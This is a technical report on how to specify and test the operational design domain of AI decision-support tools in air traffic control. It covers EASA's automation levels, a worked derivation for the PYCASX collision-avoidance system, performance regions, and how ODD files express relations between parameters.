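# Specifying and testing the operational design domain of AI decision-support tools in safety-critical control

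## Decision-support tools in control rooms and the idea of an operational design domain

An operational design domain (ODD) is a written statement of the conditions under which an automated function is meant to work. Engineers developed the idea for self-driving cars. A manufacturer might state, for example, that its system drives only on motorways, in dry weather and below a certain speed. Regulators and researchers now apply the idea to decision-support tools, which are software that gives a human operator predictions, warnings or recommended actions that the operator may accept or reject. Such tools can advise people who control trains, ships or power grids, but most of the evidence about their operating conditions comes from air traffic control.

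### The controller's task

An en-route controller handles aircraft in the cruising part of their flights, away from airports. The controller watches one block of airspace, called a sector, on a surveillance display and gives instructions to the pilots in it. The main duty is to keep every pair of aircraft at least a prescribed distance apart, called the separation minimum, either vertically or horizontally. The UK CAA's *SERA.8005 Operation of air traffic control service* sets the vertical minimum at 1,000 feet up to flight level 410 (roughly 41,000 feet) and at 2,000 feet above that. The usual horizontal minimum en route is 5 nautical miles, according to SKYbrary's *Conflict Detection*, an article in an online aviation safety library.

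A conflict is a predicted breach of these minima, and it can exist while the two aircraft are still a hundred miles apart. Finding conflicts is arguably the hardest part of the job. SKYbrary describes the search as a process of elimination. The controller first looks for aircraft at the same level, then discards pairs that clearly cannot meet, such as those whose paths never cross or those in which one aircraft follows far behind the other at the same speed. The controller then works out the minimum distance between the aircraft in each remaining pair. Climbing and descending aircraft need more checks because there may be another aircraft at each level they pass through, and because their ground speed changes along the way.

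The same article gives a worked example in which two aircraft fly level on crossing tracks. The first, PRE0405, is 100 nautical miles from the crossing point at a groundspeed of 400 knots, so it will arrive in 15 minutes. The second, REK0365, is 20 miles farther out but 60 knots faster, so it gains a mile every minute and will be only 5 miles short of the crossing point when PRE0405 reaches it. The gap will keep shrinking briefly after that, so the closest approach will be under 5 miles and the controller has to act.

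There are several ways to act, and SKYbrary's *Conflict Solving* sets out what each one costs:

- A level change works quickly. If the tracks merely cross, one aircraft can move 1,000 feet for a few minutes, to a level that normally belongs to traffic in the opposite direction. If the tracks join and stay together, the change usually has to be 2,000 feet.
- Speed control disturbs the flight least, but it takes time to produce any separation, and the controller has to keep checking that it is working.
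- Vectoring, which means giving the pilot a heading to fly, can solve almost any conflict unless weather or closed airspace blocks the available headings. It usually lengthens the flight.
- A direct routing to a point farther along the route may shorten the flight, but it often needs the agreement of the next sector and can create a new conflict while solving the old one.
- For an aircraft that must climb or descend through another's level, the controller can prescribe a vertical speed, with some margin in case the aircraft does not achieve it.

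Controllers have used software to help them detect and resolve conflicts for years. SKYbrary lists a medium-term conflict detection tool that examines trajectories automatically and displays a warning, a "what-if" probe for testing a clearance before issuing it, and a tactical tool that checks a chosen pair of aircraft and may suggest a vector. An AI tool that recommends resolutions would be used at the same point, after a person or a tool has found the conflict and before the controller has spoken to a pilot. It might propose a turn for REK0365. The controller can issue that turn, choose a level change instead, or judge that neither is needed.

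*Aircraft Conflict Resolution* (2024), which presents a generator of test problems for decision-support tools, places the controller's intervention only about 20 to 30 minutes before a conflict can occur. This distinguishes the controller's task from strategic deconfliction, which planners do hours before the flight, and from collision avoidance, which deals with imminent danger.

### Which levels of AI are decision support

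EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, classifies AI systems into levels by how they divide decisions and actions between machine and user. Its main guidance is Issue 2 of a concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, which covers Levels 1 and 2 in detail and sketches Level 3. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also lists a Level 0, for automation that has no direct contact with an end user. The right-hand column below applies the scheme to conflict resolution, using illustrative examples that are not EASA's.

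| Level | EASA's name | What the system does | A conflict tool at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Non-decisional information automation | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Sorts recorded traffic data overnight |
| 1A | Human augmentation | Supports the user in acquiring and analysing information | Predicts trajectories and flags a pair |
| 1B | Human assistance | Supports the user's choice between courses of action | Proposes one or more resolutions |
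| 2A | Human-AI cooperation | Decides and acts under the user's direction; the user keeps full authority | Sends a resolution to the aircraft while the controller checks each step |
| 2B | Human-AI collaboration | Takes some decisions itself and shares out tasks with the user in real time | Handles some conflicts while the controller handles others |
| 3A | Safeguarded advanced automation | Decides and acts; the user can override it when an alert calls for this | Runs the sector and alerts a supervisor |
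| 3B | Non-supervised advanced automation | Decides and acts with no user involved | Runs the sector alone |

Decision support here means Level 1 in EASA's classification. EASA reserves the phrase "support to decision-making" for Level 1B, where the user selects among options, even if the only options are to accept a suggestion or amend it. But a Level 1A warning also reaches a person who must decide how to respond, and it can mislead that person in much the same way as a bad recommendation. Level 0 is excluded because no operator receives its output directly, and Level 2 and above are excluded because the system can carry out actions itself.

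The border between Level 1 and Level 2A is less clear than the table suggests. One difficult case is a tool that transmits an instruction once the controller clicks "accept". EASA writes in its overview of the levels that the user implements all actions at Level 1, but later notes that implementation at Level 1 can be automatic and that this doesn't affect the classification. Yet its description of Level 2A includes systems that automatically carry out a course of action the user has chosen. These passages are hard to reconcile. EASA's rule for doubtful cases is to assume the higher level, which makes the one-click tool Level 2A. The level also depends on the highest capability the system offers, so a tool that can act on its own stays at Level 2 even when the controller uses it only for advice.

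EASA is still revising the scheme, and in June 2026 it released a proposed Issue 3 for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The proposal adds guidance for Level 3 and for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error in a simulated environment. Issue 2 does not cover reinforcement learning.

### Where the operational design domain comes from

The standard definition of an operational design domain (ODD) was written for road vehicles. It comes from J3016, the reference vocabulary for driving automation published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) reproduces the definition from the 2018 edition: the ODD is the "operating conditions" under which a particular driving automation system, or a feature of one, is "specifically designed to function". The accompanying text gives an open-ended list of examples, including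 restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent.

The ODD was defined partly to make manufacturers' claims comparable. A low-speed shuttle and a motorway chauffeur are both "self-driving", but ASAM, a standards association for vehicle development and testing, notes in its OpenODD concept paper that their domains have little in common. The shuttle may share predefined urban routes with pedestrians and cyclists, while the chauffeur may need a divided four-lane motorway and a dry road. An industry consortium, the AVSC, published a common framework for describing ODDs and offered it to developers as a way to explain their vehicles to public agencies and the general public. Mobility Engineering reported in *New Best Practice Establishes Commonly Defined Terms, Conceptual Framework for ADS ODD* that guidance until then had been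 very general, with each manufacturer describing the ODD of its own product. One aim of the framework was to bring users' expectations into line with what the vehicles could do.

The domain is also used in testing, because it determines which situations a vehicle may meet and therefore what a safety evaluation has to include. The international standard for specifying ODDs, *Road Vehicles*, applies mainly to SAE's driving levels 3 and 4 (a separate scale from EASA's), since a level 5 vehicle could by definition drive anywhere and would have no limits to specify.

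Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that J3016 leaves "operating condition" and "restriction" undefined, so two engineering teams can read the same ODD differently. He also stresses that an ODD belongs to one system and changes whenever the system's designers change a sensor. Both points also apply to control rooms, where a retrained conflict tool may need a new ODD even if the sector, traffic and controllers stay the same.

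Aviation has begun to adopt the idea of an ODD, and researchers have drafted a first one for an air traffic assistant. The terminology has become more complicated, because EASA reserves "ODD" for the component that contains the trained model and calls the operating conditions of the whole system its "operational domain".

### A car outside its domain, and an adviser outside its own

Under guidance from the University of York, developers of automated vehicles must show that the vehicle operates safely within its ODD, detects when the ODD's conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. It can do this by handing control back to a human driver or by achieving a minimum-risk condition, such as a stop at the roadside. If developers cannot show sufficient safety within the ODD, they may have to narrow it.

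All of this follows from the car doing the driving. If fog forms while a system designed for clear weather is driving, a person or another system has to take over within seconds.

A Level 1 tool is never in control, so it has no control to hand back when it leaves its ODD. Suppose that thunderstorms build up in a sector and pilots begin to steer around them. SKYbrary describes these flights as a special challenge because they are harder to predict and the controller has to enter every change of route into the system. If the controller falls behind with the updates, the support tools may become less useful. A recommendation tool that uses those routes, and whose ODD assumes that aircraft follow them, is then outside its domain, though there may be no visible sign of this. It can keep producing recommendations in the usual format for aircraft that are no longer where it assumes they will be,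 and the controller can keep following them.

A qualified controller can ignore a tool's bad advice, which a passenger in a driverless car cannot do, so a Level 1 tool needs no emergency manoeuvre of its own. This makes the problem easier than it is for a driverless car, but only if the controller can tell good advice from bad when it matters. In the thunderstorm example, the weather that degrades the tool also adds to the controller's workload, which leaves less time for checking. EASA warns in its conference paper that operators may trust a system's outputs too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself.

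Switching the tool off differs from stopping a car because the aircraft keep flying, and a controller who had been relying on recommendations must now find every resolution unaided. Some designs for more automated systems include a planned fallback. In the *A.3. Automation roadmap* from SESAR JU, the European partnership for air traffic research, a level 4 system works autonomously under human supervision and suggests returning to a lower level when it detects a risk of leaving its design parameters. An advisory tool has no such level to fall back from and can only give advice, give it with a warning, or withhold it.

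### Scenes, scenarios and two kinds of simulation

To find out how a tool behaves inside and outside its ODD, engineers describe traffic in a form that a simulator can run. The basic unit is the scene, a snapshot of one instant. In the earlier example, the scene at the moment of measurement contains PRE0405 at 100 miles from the crossing point and 400 knots, and REK0365 at 120 miles and 460 knots, both at the same level. A scenario is a sequence of scenes over time. In this example, the two aircraft approach, the tool recommends a turn, the controller accepts it or does not, and the aircraft pass.

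A logical scenario gives ranges for its parameters. It might specify two aircraft at the same altitude on tracks that cross at an angle between 30 and 150 degrees, with the second aircraft 10 to 30 miles farther out than the first and up to 80 knots faster. A concrete scenario fixes every value and is the only kind a simulator can run.

The difference matters because small changes within a logical scenario can alter the outcome. Let g be the distance that the second aircraft still has to fly to the crossing point when the first one passes it, v₁ and v₂ their groundspeeds, and θ the angle between their directions of flight. If neither aircraft turns or changes speed, elementary geometry gives the closest approach:

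d = g · v₁ · sin θ / √(v₁² + v₂² − 2 · v₁ · v₂ · cos θ)

With tracks at right angles and REK0365 at 460 knots, g is 5 miles and d is about 3.3 miles, which is a conflict. At 440 knots, g is 10 miles and d is about 6.7 miles, and the controller does not need to act. The threshold between the two outcomes is just below 450 knots, and a change in the wind could easily move the pair across it.

EASA uses "scenario" in a slightly different sense, to mean a sequence of actions taken in response to a triggering event in order to fulfil a task. This definition centres on the user's work rather than the aircraft's movement. EASA also wants the scenarios to include cases in which the AI-based system does not perform as expected.

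Engineers can run a concrete scenario as a fast-time simulation or a human-in-the-loop simulation. In a fast-time simulation, software plays every part and the clock runs as fast as the computer allows, so engineers can run thousands of variants. A rule stands in for the controller, such as accepting every recommendation after ten seconds, and the results depend on that rule. In a human-in-the-loop simulation, qualified people do the work in real time. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes a platform that supports human-in-the-loop simulation. It reproduces the airspace of the London Area Control Centre from real surveillance data, flight plans, coordination procedures and weather, together with a probabilistic model of aircraft performance. Its developers built it to train and assess AI agents. Human-in-the-loop simulations can show whether a controller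 follows a bad recommendation, which fast-time simulations cannot. But a thousand twenty-minute scenarios would occupy one controller for more than 330 hours.

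## Whose conditions they are: the service, the tool or the learned component

Whether a test scenario is inside or outside a domain depends on what the domain belongs to. In a control room, that could be at least three things: the air traffic service, the decision-support tool or the tool's learned component. A limit that is right for one can be wrong for the others. The air traffic service has to run the sector in whatever conditions arise, including thunderstorms and equipment failures. Engineers design the tool for some of those conditions. The learned component, which contains the trained model, does only some of the tool's work and may receive the traffic as only a short list of numbers.

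### Intended use, concept of operations and two kinds of domain

The intended use is what the tool is for. EASA uses the phrase in its 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 2), when it asks for training data that support the intended use, but does not define it in the glossary. EASA's conference paper of September 2026 comes closer to a definition by suggesting questions for authorities to ask applicants, including which high-level task the system supports, which decision or action it may influence, and what people should not use it for.

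Listing conditions cannot answer that last question. Suppose a tool forecasts how many aircraft will be in a sector an hour from now, and a traffic manager uses the forecast to decide whether to delay some departures. If the tool forecasts 14 aircraft and 12 arrive, the error does little harm. Now suppose a controller in the same sector, on the same afternoon, uses the tool's underlying trajectories to judge whether two aircraft will pass 5 miles apart. Errors that hardly matter in a count can hide a conflict. The weather, traffic and airspace are the same in both cases, so a tool can be inside its domain and still be misused.

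A concept of operations, or ConOps, describes how people will work with the tool. EASA defines it as a "human-centric document" that sets out operational scenarios from the users' viewpoint. It names the users and their goals, divides tasks between them and the system, explains how they will interact with it, and records risks the developer already knows about. For the conflict tool, the ConOps would state that the tool proposes a turn, that the controller checks it against the rest of the traffic, and that only the controller speaks to the pilot.

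The operational domain (OD) is the part of the ConOps that deals with conditions. EASA defines it as the conditions the developer designed the whole AI-based system to work in, which must agree with the ConOps. Aviation engineers have long recorded such conditions, but EASA considers existing practice too informal for systems that learn from data. It also refers to an older definition of "foreseeable conditions" from aircraft certification, which covers normal, non-normal and emergency operation.

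EASA defines the operational design domain (ODD) in almost the same way, but applies it to the learned component. This component includes the trained model and the conventional software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. Its ODD must give the distribution of each parameter as well as its range. For example, a network might have been trained on traffic in which nine out of ten aircraft were flying level. If an airline opens a new base nearby and half the traffic is now climbing or descending, every aircraft may still be within the permitted ranges, but this mixture of traffic was rare in the training data.

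Most writing outside EASA follows the carmakers and uses "ODD" for the conditions of the whole system. Below, "ODD" alone means the conditions of the whole tool, and "component ODD" means those of the learned component.

In air traffic control, EU law defines a functional system as a combination of procedures, human resources and equipment. EASA tells applicants to take such definitions into account when they decide what their AI-based system is. Two developers could therefore write different ODs for the same software, because the number of controllers on duty is an operating condition if the system is only the software, but the controllers are part of the system if it is the whole functional system.

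### How the two domains can differ

The component ODD refines the OD, and EASA asks developers to trace its parameters back to the corresponding OD parameters where they exist. The ranges can differ, and the component's is usually narrower because the model meets its requirements in only part of the OD. For example, a conflict tool might have an OD of up to 20 aircraft in the sector, while its network performs well enough only up to 15. The developer then has to handle the cases from 16 to 20 by some other means, such as a conventional algorithm or a message that no recommendation is available, because the OD still includes them.

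In exceptional cases, the component's range is wider. Developers may train a network on closing speeds that never occur in the sector because the extra data improve its performance at speeds that do occur. Some component parameters have no counterpart in the OD. EASA's examples include camera contrast and microphone sensitivity, which affect a model but would mean little to the person using the system.

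### From concept of operations to component ODD: a worked case

EASA states what developers must produce but prescribes no method for producing it. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) make one of the fullest attempts to supply a method in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*. They applied their method to PYCASX, an experimental system that gives pilots last-resort advice when another aircraft is on a collision course. PYCASX is airborne and works on a scale of seconds, but like a controller's conflict tool, it advises a person who then acts.

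PYCASX is modelled on ACAS X, which takes its advice from precalculated tables. These tables are hard to fit on current certified aircraft hardware, so researchers have used neural networks to compress them. The compression loses some information, and one proposed remedy is to pair the networks with sparse lookup tables that restore the exact values.

The first step is the concept of operations (ConOps). PYCASX operates in European class C airspace, and each aircraft broadcasts its position and speed through ADS-B. When a collision threatens, PYCASX recommends a vertical or horizontal manoeuvre. The two aircraft do not coordinate their manoeuvres, and the pilots must judge whether the advice is safe before they follow it.

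The second step turns this description into an OD. The team adapted a six-layer model of road traffic to find the relevant attributes of the airspace, then marked each as included or excluded in a 37-row table. The OD includes altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet, airspeeds up to 600 knots and vertical rates up to 5,000 feet per minute in either direction. It excludes adverse weather, terrain and structures. Any attribute missing from the table is assumed to have no effect on the system, and the developers must later check this assumption.

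A functional decomposition comes third and divides the system's work among its parts. PYCASX has to detect other aircraft, decide whether a collision is imminent and which advice to give, and present that advice to the pilots. Only the choice of advice uses machine learning, with two learned components, VCAS for vertical manoeuvres and HCAS for horizontal ones. Each needs its own component ODD because each is developed from its own data set.

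In the fourth step, the team checked whether each attribute in the OD mattered to the component's function, either as a physical range or as an influence on how aircraft behave. They then translated the relevant attributes into terms that the component can perceive, and looked for further conditions in the sensors, a model of the encounter and existing data. The table shows what happened to some of the attributes when the team derived the VCAS component ODD.

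| In the OD of PYCASX | In the component ODD of VCAS | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude 10,000 to 66,000 ft | Relative altitude −10,000 to +10,000 ft | The component uses only the difference in height |
| Latitude and longitude | Dropped | Vertical advice does not depend on position |
| Flight rules and route type | Kept | They affect how aircraft behave |
| Terrain and structures excluded | Dropped | Other systems warn about them |
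| Vertical rate up to 5,000 ft/min | Kept | It is part of the encounter |
| GPS positioning | GPS inaccuracy: none | The team assumed that errors are negligible |
| A pilot, on board or remote | Pilot reaction time: 0 seconds | The team followed earlier research |

The limit on relative altitude follows from other entries. The component considers encounters up to 60 seconds before loss of separation. In that time, one aircraft climbing and another descending, each at 5,000 feet per minute, can close a gap of at most 10,000 feet. A similar calculation fits the horizontal component. Two aircraft flying head-on, each at 600 knots, close 20 nautical miles (about 121,500 feet) in a minute, and the maximum distance in the HCAS table is 122,000 feet. This traceability is the method's main strength, because if someone raises the speed limit in the OD, the engineers can find every number that has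 to change with it.

The derivation also shows that a system can be outside its OD while its learned component is still within the numerical limits of its ODD. An encounter at 5,000 feet, with the intruder 500 feet higher and 40 seconds away, is outside the OD of PYCASX, whose floor is 10,000 feet. But the VCAS component ODD contains no absolute altitude, so the encounter can still satisfy all its numerical limits. A monitor that checks only the learned component's inputs would not detect that the system had left its OD.

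Pilot reaction time creates the opposite mismatch. The OD sets no limit on it, so a pilot who takes five seconds to react is an ordinary user, but the component ODD fixes it at zero and excludes that pilot. Read literally, the component ODD excludes every real encounter, because nobody reacts instantly and no GPS receiver is free of error. This matters little in a demonstration of method, but in a real approval it would leave the developer with evidence about conditions that never occur.

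Werner and colleagues compare their result with an earlier component ODD for the same task, produced by MLEAP, a research project on approving machine learning in aviation. The MLEAP version has only six parameters. It extends to 101 seconds before loss of separation, compared with 60 in theirs, and to distances of about 185,000 feet. Werner and colleagues object that it omits the type of aircraft, which would allow helicopters into the training data, and the turning ability of the user's own aircraft, which can change the best advice. Both objections seem right. But the two teams arrived at different parameters and ranges for the same use case, which suggests that a component ODD is partly a design decision. Werner and colleagues accept that sorting the attributes depends on the developers' subjective judgement.

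Their own version also has gaps. They judge that it fully meets eight of the eleven EASA requirements they considered and partly meets the other three. The distribution column is blank except for constants, because most distributions depend on data that nobody has yet collected. This is a problem for the concept, since the component ODD is supposed to guide the collection of those data. Werner and colleagues found EASA unclear on whether developers may derive a component ODD from data or must work downwards from the system's requirements, and they chose to work downwards. Their table also cannot express a range that depends on another parameter, although EASA wants such dependencies taken into account.

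### The ODD, the tested region and the performance region

A tool may not work everywhere in its written operational design domain (ODD). Operating conditions can be described as points in a parameter space, whose axes are quantities such as traffic count and closing speed. Three regions of this space are easy to confuse. The ODD is the region where the developer intends the tool to work. The tested region is where someone has run tests. The performance region is where the tool performs acceptably, whether or not the ODD includes it.

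The performance region needs a more careful definition, because the same listed conditions can produce a good recommendation on one day and a bad one on the next. Let x be a point in the parameter space, p(x) the probability that the tool gives unacceptable advice at that point, and ε the highest probability that the service will tolerate. The performance region is then:

P = { x : p(x) ≤ ε }

Nobody can observe P directly. If engineers run 300 independent tests under conditions x and see no failure, they can conclude with 95% confidence that p(x) is below about 1%. To show with the same confidence that it is below one in a million, they would need about three million tests without a failure at that single point. In practice they test some points and assume that neighbouring points behave alike. This assumption is weakest where a small change in conditions reverses the right answer, as it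 did for the crossing pair PRE0405 and REK0365.

The three regions also change for different reasons. Someone can enlarge the ODD in a minute by editing its definition, while the tested region grows only as fast as people can run tests. The performance region may shift quickly when engineers retrain the model, which may invalidate earlier test results. It can also shift when the tool hasn't changed. For example, if airlines adopt new climb procedures, p(x) may rise at points where it used to be low. EASA calls this model drift and wants developers to have methods for detecting it.

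The performance region also depends on what counts as acceptable. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, criticises AI developers for treating a system as safe when it does what its designers intended. In safety engineering, she argues, a system can meet its specification and still cause harm. Her example is a driverless car that must move into the correct lane before a turn, with a separate safety requirement not to cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner sharply. For a conflict tool, the specification might be to keep each pair of aircraft 5 miles apart. A turn that achieves this for one pair but leaves the next sector with a worse problem should count as a failure. If the tests measure only the first pair, the performance region will look too large.

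### Inside or outside, performing or failing

Combining the ODD with the performance region gives four cases. For example, a conflict tool's ODD might allow up to 15 aircraft in the sector and winds that differ from the forecast by up to 20 knots.

On a normal day, with ten aircraft and a nearly correct forecast, the tool finds a conflict and recommends a turn that resolves it. The tool is inside its ODD and performing, which is the situation the ODD is meant to describe. But one success adds very little evidence, so the service needs tests across the whole ODD before it relies on the tool, and records of live performance afterwards in case the performance region shifts.

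Suppose the tailwind behind REK0365 is 20 knots stronger than forecast. The tool predicts a groundspeed of 440 knots and a closest approach of 6.7 miles, so it gives no warning. The aircraft is flying at 460 knots and would pass 3.3 miles from PRE0405. The wind error is at the limit of the ODD but still within it, so the tool is failing inside its ODD. For an advisory tool this is arguably the worst of the four cases, because the controller has reason to trust the advice. The developer must either improve the tool or narrow the ODD, perhaps to wind errors of up to 10 knots, and the service must warn its controllers in the meantime.

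Narrowing a range helps only if one of the listed parameters separates the failures from the successes. If the ODD has no parameter for aircraft leaving their planned routes, for example, an afternoon of thunderstorms can have the same parameter values as a calm one. EASA calls data of this kind a novelty, meaning that it is inside the ODD according to the existing parameters but would be outside if the developer had described the ODD properly with at least one more. An outlier is outside the range of at least one listed parameter. Software can find outliers by comparing values with limits, but it cannot find novelties this way, so someone has to start by investigating the failure and adding the missing parameter.

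Next, suppose the sector fills to 18 aircraft, which puts the tool outside its ODD, but its recommendations remain good. Controllers may be right to conclude that the limit of 15 is overcautious, but an afternoon of good advice is weak evidence for this. Such an afternoon is quite likely even if the tool fails once in every fifty recommendations, which could be far too often. Until someone has tested the tool with 16 to 18 aircraft, the service should treat its advice in that range as unsupported. This may deprive controllers of good advice when they are busiest, which is a reason to run the tests and, if the results are good enough, to extend the ODD.

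In the remaining case there are again 18 aircraft, and the tool recommends a turn into the path of a third aircraft. The tool is outside its ODD and failing. The developer never claimed that the learned component would work in these conditions, so the failure does not show that the component is defective. But if the controller received the recommendation in the same form as any other, the tool as a whole has a fault, because nothing in it detected the exit from the ODD or marked the advice as unreliable.

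The controller usually cannot tell whether the tool is performing well while using it, because the outcome becomes clear only later. But anyone can immediately check whether the sector holds more than 15 aircraft. An ODD is useful in practice because it lets people rely on conditions they can check beforehand instead of a result they would learn only afterwards. This works only as well as the ODD matches the performance region, and engineers can examine that match only where they have tested.

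### Can a general-purpose model have an ODD?

All these definitions assume a learned component built for a known task. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, has no single task, and Khlaaf argues that it has so many possible applications that evaluating the risks becomes intractable. Most assessments examine such a model's general properties without considering where it will be used. Khlaaf proposes giving the model an ODD for a selected application, using a set of categories devised for AI. Assessors would then identify the hazards within that domain, estimate their severity and likelihood, and look for ways the system could end up operating outside the domain's limits.

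An obvious objection is that the inputs of a general-purpose model have no natural scales on which to define a range. VCAS receives quantities such as relative altitude and vertical rate, which have units and an order, so their ranges are clear. Text also has measurable properties, such as length and language, but two messages can match on all of them and differ in the one word that matters. For example, "descend when clear of traffic" and "descend now, clear of traffic" would be close together on almost any simple scale. EASA defines an outlier as data beyond the range of at least one parameter, and this definition is of little use where nobody can name the parameters.

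Other machine-learning models share this difficulty. EASA acknowledges that some parameters, especially in computer vision, need a "semantic approach", which defines them by meaning instead of by measurement. Werner and colleagues add that developers often do not know which patterns in the data most influence a deep learning model. The problem is worse for language models because their input can be almost anything.

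The objection is much stronger against a component ODD than against an ODD for the tool. A control-room assistant built on a language model would still serve a particular sector, with measurable traffic and a known type of user, and its developer could write down limits for all of these. The developer could also restrict what reaches the model. The inputs have axes again if the software sends only structured fields, such as the levels, tracks and speeds of two aircraft, but not if controllers can type free text.

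Restricting a general-purpose model's inputs does not meet EASA's expectation that applicants collect training data in accordance with the defined component ODD. Another company has usually gathered the data and trained the model before the tool's developer writes any ODD. The developer can test the model within the new limits but cannot show that the training data covered them. Khlaaf's proposal therefore seems workable for defining and assessing a particular application, but it does not give the underlying model the kind of component ODD that EASA intends.

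### What the rules now require

EASA's definitions are not yet binding. The agency describes Issue 2 as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, but is using it as the basis for formal rules. The terms of reference for that work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, divide it into four parts: a general framework, the accompanying guidance, and a separate adaptation for each of two groups of aviation domains. The regulations to be amended include those on air traffic management and controller licensing, so the eventual rules should apply in control rooms as well as cockpits.

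The legal impetus comes from the EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in phases. Chapter III, Section 2 sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The Act uses the term "intended purpose" rather than ODD, and defines it to include the context and conditions of use. The term therefore covers much of what EASA divides between intended use, ConOps and OD. Article 108 connects the high-risk requirements to existing aviation safety law, and EASA is responsible for turning them into aviation rules.

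The first result was a formal draft, NPA 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that responds to Chapter III, Section 2 and could later extend to other aviation domains. A training manager quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists the operational domain among the draft's main subjects, alongside risk assessment and human-centred design.

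Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper followed in June 2026. Its additions include symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge. EASA mentions no change to the definitions of OD and ODD in its announcement. It calls Issue 3 the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap. Two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE, are preparing a process for certifying AI in aviation products. Werner and colleagues report that drafts of this process use a similar notion of the component ODD, and they expected first publication in 2026.

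A second formal proposal, which would apply the framework to the rules of the individual aviation domains, was due in 2026, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). It does not seem to have appeared by early September. In the conference paper that month, EASA listed NPA 2025-07 and Proposed Issue 3 among its recent work but did not mention a second proposal. The first two numbered drafts of the year are on other subjects. The first is about aerodromes, according to EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*, and the second, EASA's *NPA 2026-02* (2026), is about environmental protection. Until the second AI proposal appears, the developer of a conflict tool has only general draft specifications that have not been adapted to air traffic control.

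## How the conditions are written down: parameters, ranges and relations

An ODD description has two parts, which Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) call the taxonomy and the ontology in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*. The taxonomy lists the parameters and their ranges, such as 0 to 15 aircraft in the sector. The ontology describes how the parameters are related. For example, a car's speed determines how tightly it can turn, and the weather affects an aircraft's landing speed. People who know the work can supply many of the ranges fairly easily. The relations are harder to specify, and Christensen and colleagues consider some, such as those that depend on the weather, almost impossible to define beforehand.

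Below, "taxonomy" means a list of operating conditions together with the limits for one tool. Driving standards use the word for the list alone. BSI's *PAS 1883* provides such a list for automated vehicles, and ISO (2023) sets requirements for a hierarchical one, in which broad headings divide into more specific conditions. Shakeri objects that such a list covers what any vehicle might meet, so it describes the operational domain and becomes part of an ODD only when the developer of a particular system adds limits.

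### Two permitted values, one excluded pair

The following example is illustrative, and its numbers do not come from a real tool. A conflict tool accepts pairs of aircraft that close on each other at up to 900 knots, and it accepts detection distances from 40 nautical miles upwards. After detection, the tool has to produce a recommendation, the controller has to judge it and speak to the pilot, and the aircraft has to turn. The designers allow T = 4 minutes for all this before separation falls to 5 miles, although the time really needed depends partly on the controller. If the two aircraft fly straight towards each other, with d the distance between them and v their closing speed, the time available is:

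t = (d − 5) / v

A closing speed of 900 knots is 15 miles a minute, so a pair detected at 40 miles leaves (40 − 5)/15 = 2.3 minutes. At 450 knots, the same distance leaves 4.7 minutes. A table of ranges permits both pairs, because 900 knots and 40 miles are each allowed. Yet the tool cannot do its job for the first pair, which should be outside the ODD. The missing relation is:

(d − 5) / v ≥ T

Without this relation, the developer can exclude the bad combinations of speed and distance only by narrowing a range, which also excludes acceptable ones. Suppose closing speeds run from 300 to 900 knots and detection distances from 40 to 100 miles. On a chart of speed against distance, the relation cuts a triangle from one corner of the rectangle, about 13% of its area. Raising the minimum distance to 65 miles would also remove the triangle, but it would remove about 42% of the rectangle, most of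 it acceptable. Lowering the maximum speed to 525 knots would remove more than 60%. These percentages are shares of the chart's area, not of the traffic. In a sector where most conflicts involve fast, nearly head-on pairs of aircraft, the small triangle could contain a large part of the conflicts the tool handles.

### Tables and machine-readable files

The simplest description is a table with one row for each parameter, like the one Werner and colleagues wrote for PYCASX. Such a table is easy to review but has no natural place for a relation between two parameters.

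In April 2025, ASAM released version 1.0.0 of OpenODD, its standard for machine-readable descriptions of operational design domains (ASAM, 2025). The standard combines a taxonomy with modular rules that include or exclude particular conditions. Developers can write these in a spreadsheet, in YAML (a plain-text format that people and software can both read) or in ASAM's language for describing driving scenarios.

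*VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) gives a small example of an ODD written in YAML, for a parking assistant. The ODD covers spaces that are longer than 12 metres and on a curve. It excludes a space that has a puddle or snow on its surface and also lies on the shoulder or partly in the car's own lane. A snowy 13-metre space on the shoulder of a curve is therefore outside the ODD, although neither the snow nor the shoulder alone would exclude it. The file thus expresses a limited kind of relation by excluding a combination of fixed values.

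Rafie and colleagues built a tool that translates such files into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that checks whether any set of values can satisfy all the constraints. The solver can check a situation against the ODD, or check the ODD itself for contradictions, such as two rules that together exclude every situation. The researchers tested up to 5,000 situations against one description with six variables and another with 1,000 variables, and the running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations.

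Every rule in the parking example compares an attribute with a fixed value. The conflict tool needs a rule that compares two attributes with each other, and Rafie and colleagues show none. Shakeri's notation has the same restriction, since each basic statement sets one attribute against one constant. Christensen and colleagues conclude that it cannot handle constraints imposed by combinations of parameters. This goes a little too far, because Shakeri lets developers join statements with "and" and negate them with "not". They could write:

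not (closing speed above 525 knots and distance below 65 miles)

This removes the bad triangle along with an equal area of acceptable pairs. The developer can cut the acceptable area lost to a third by replacing the single rule with three steps, which require about 48 miles up to 650 knots, 57 miles up to 775 knots and 65 miles up to 900 knots. But the value of T no longer appears in the file. If trials show that controllers need 5 minutes, someone has to recalculate every step, and a colleague who inherits the file may not realise that all the numbers came from one formula.

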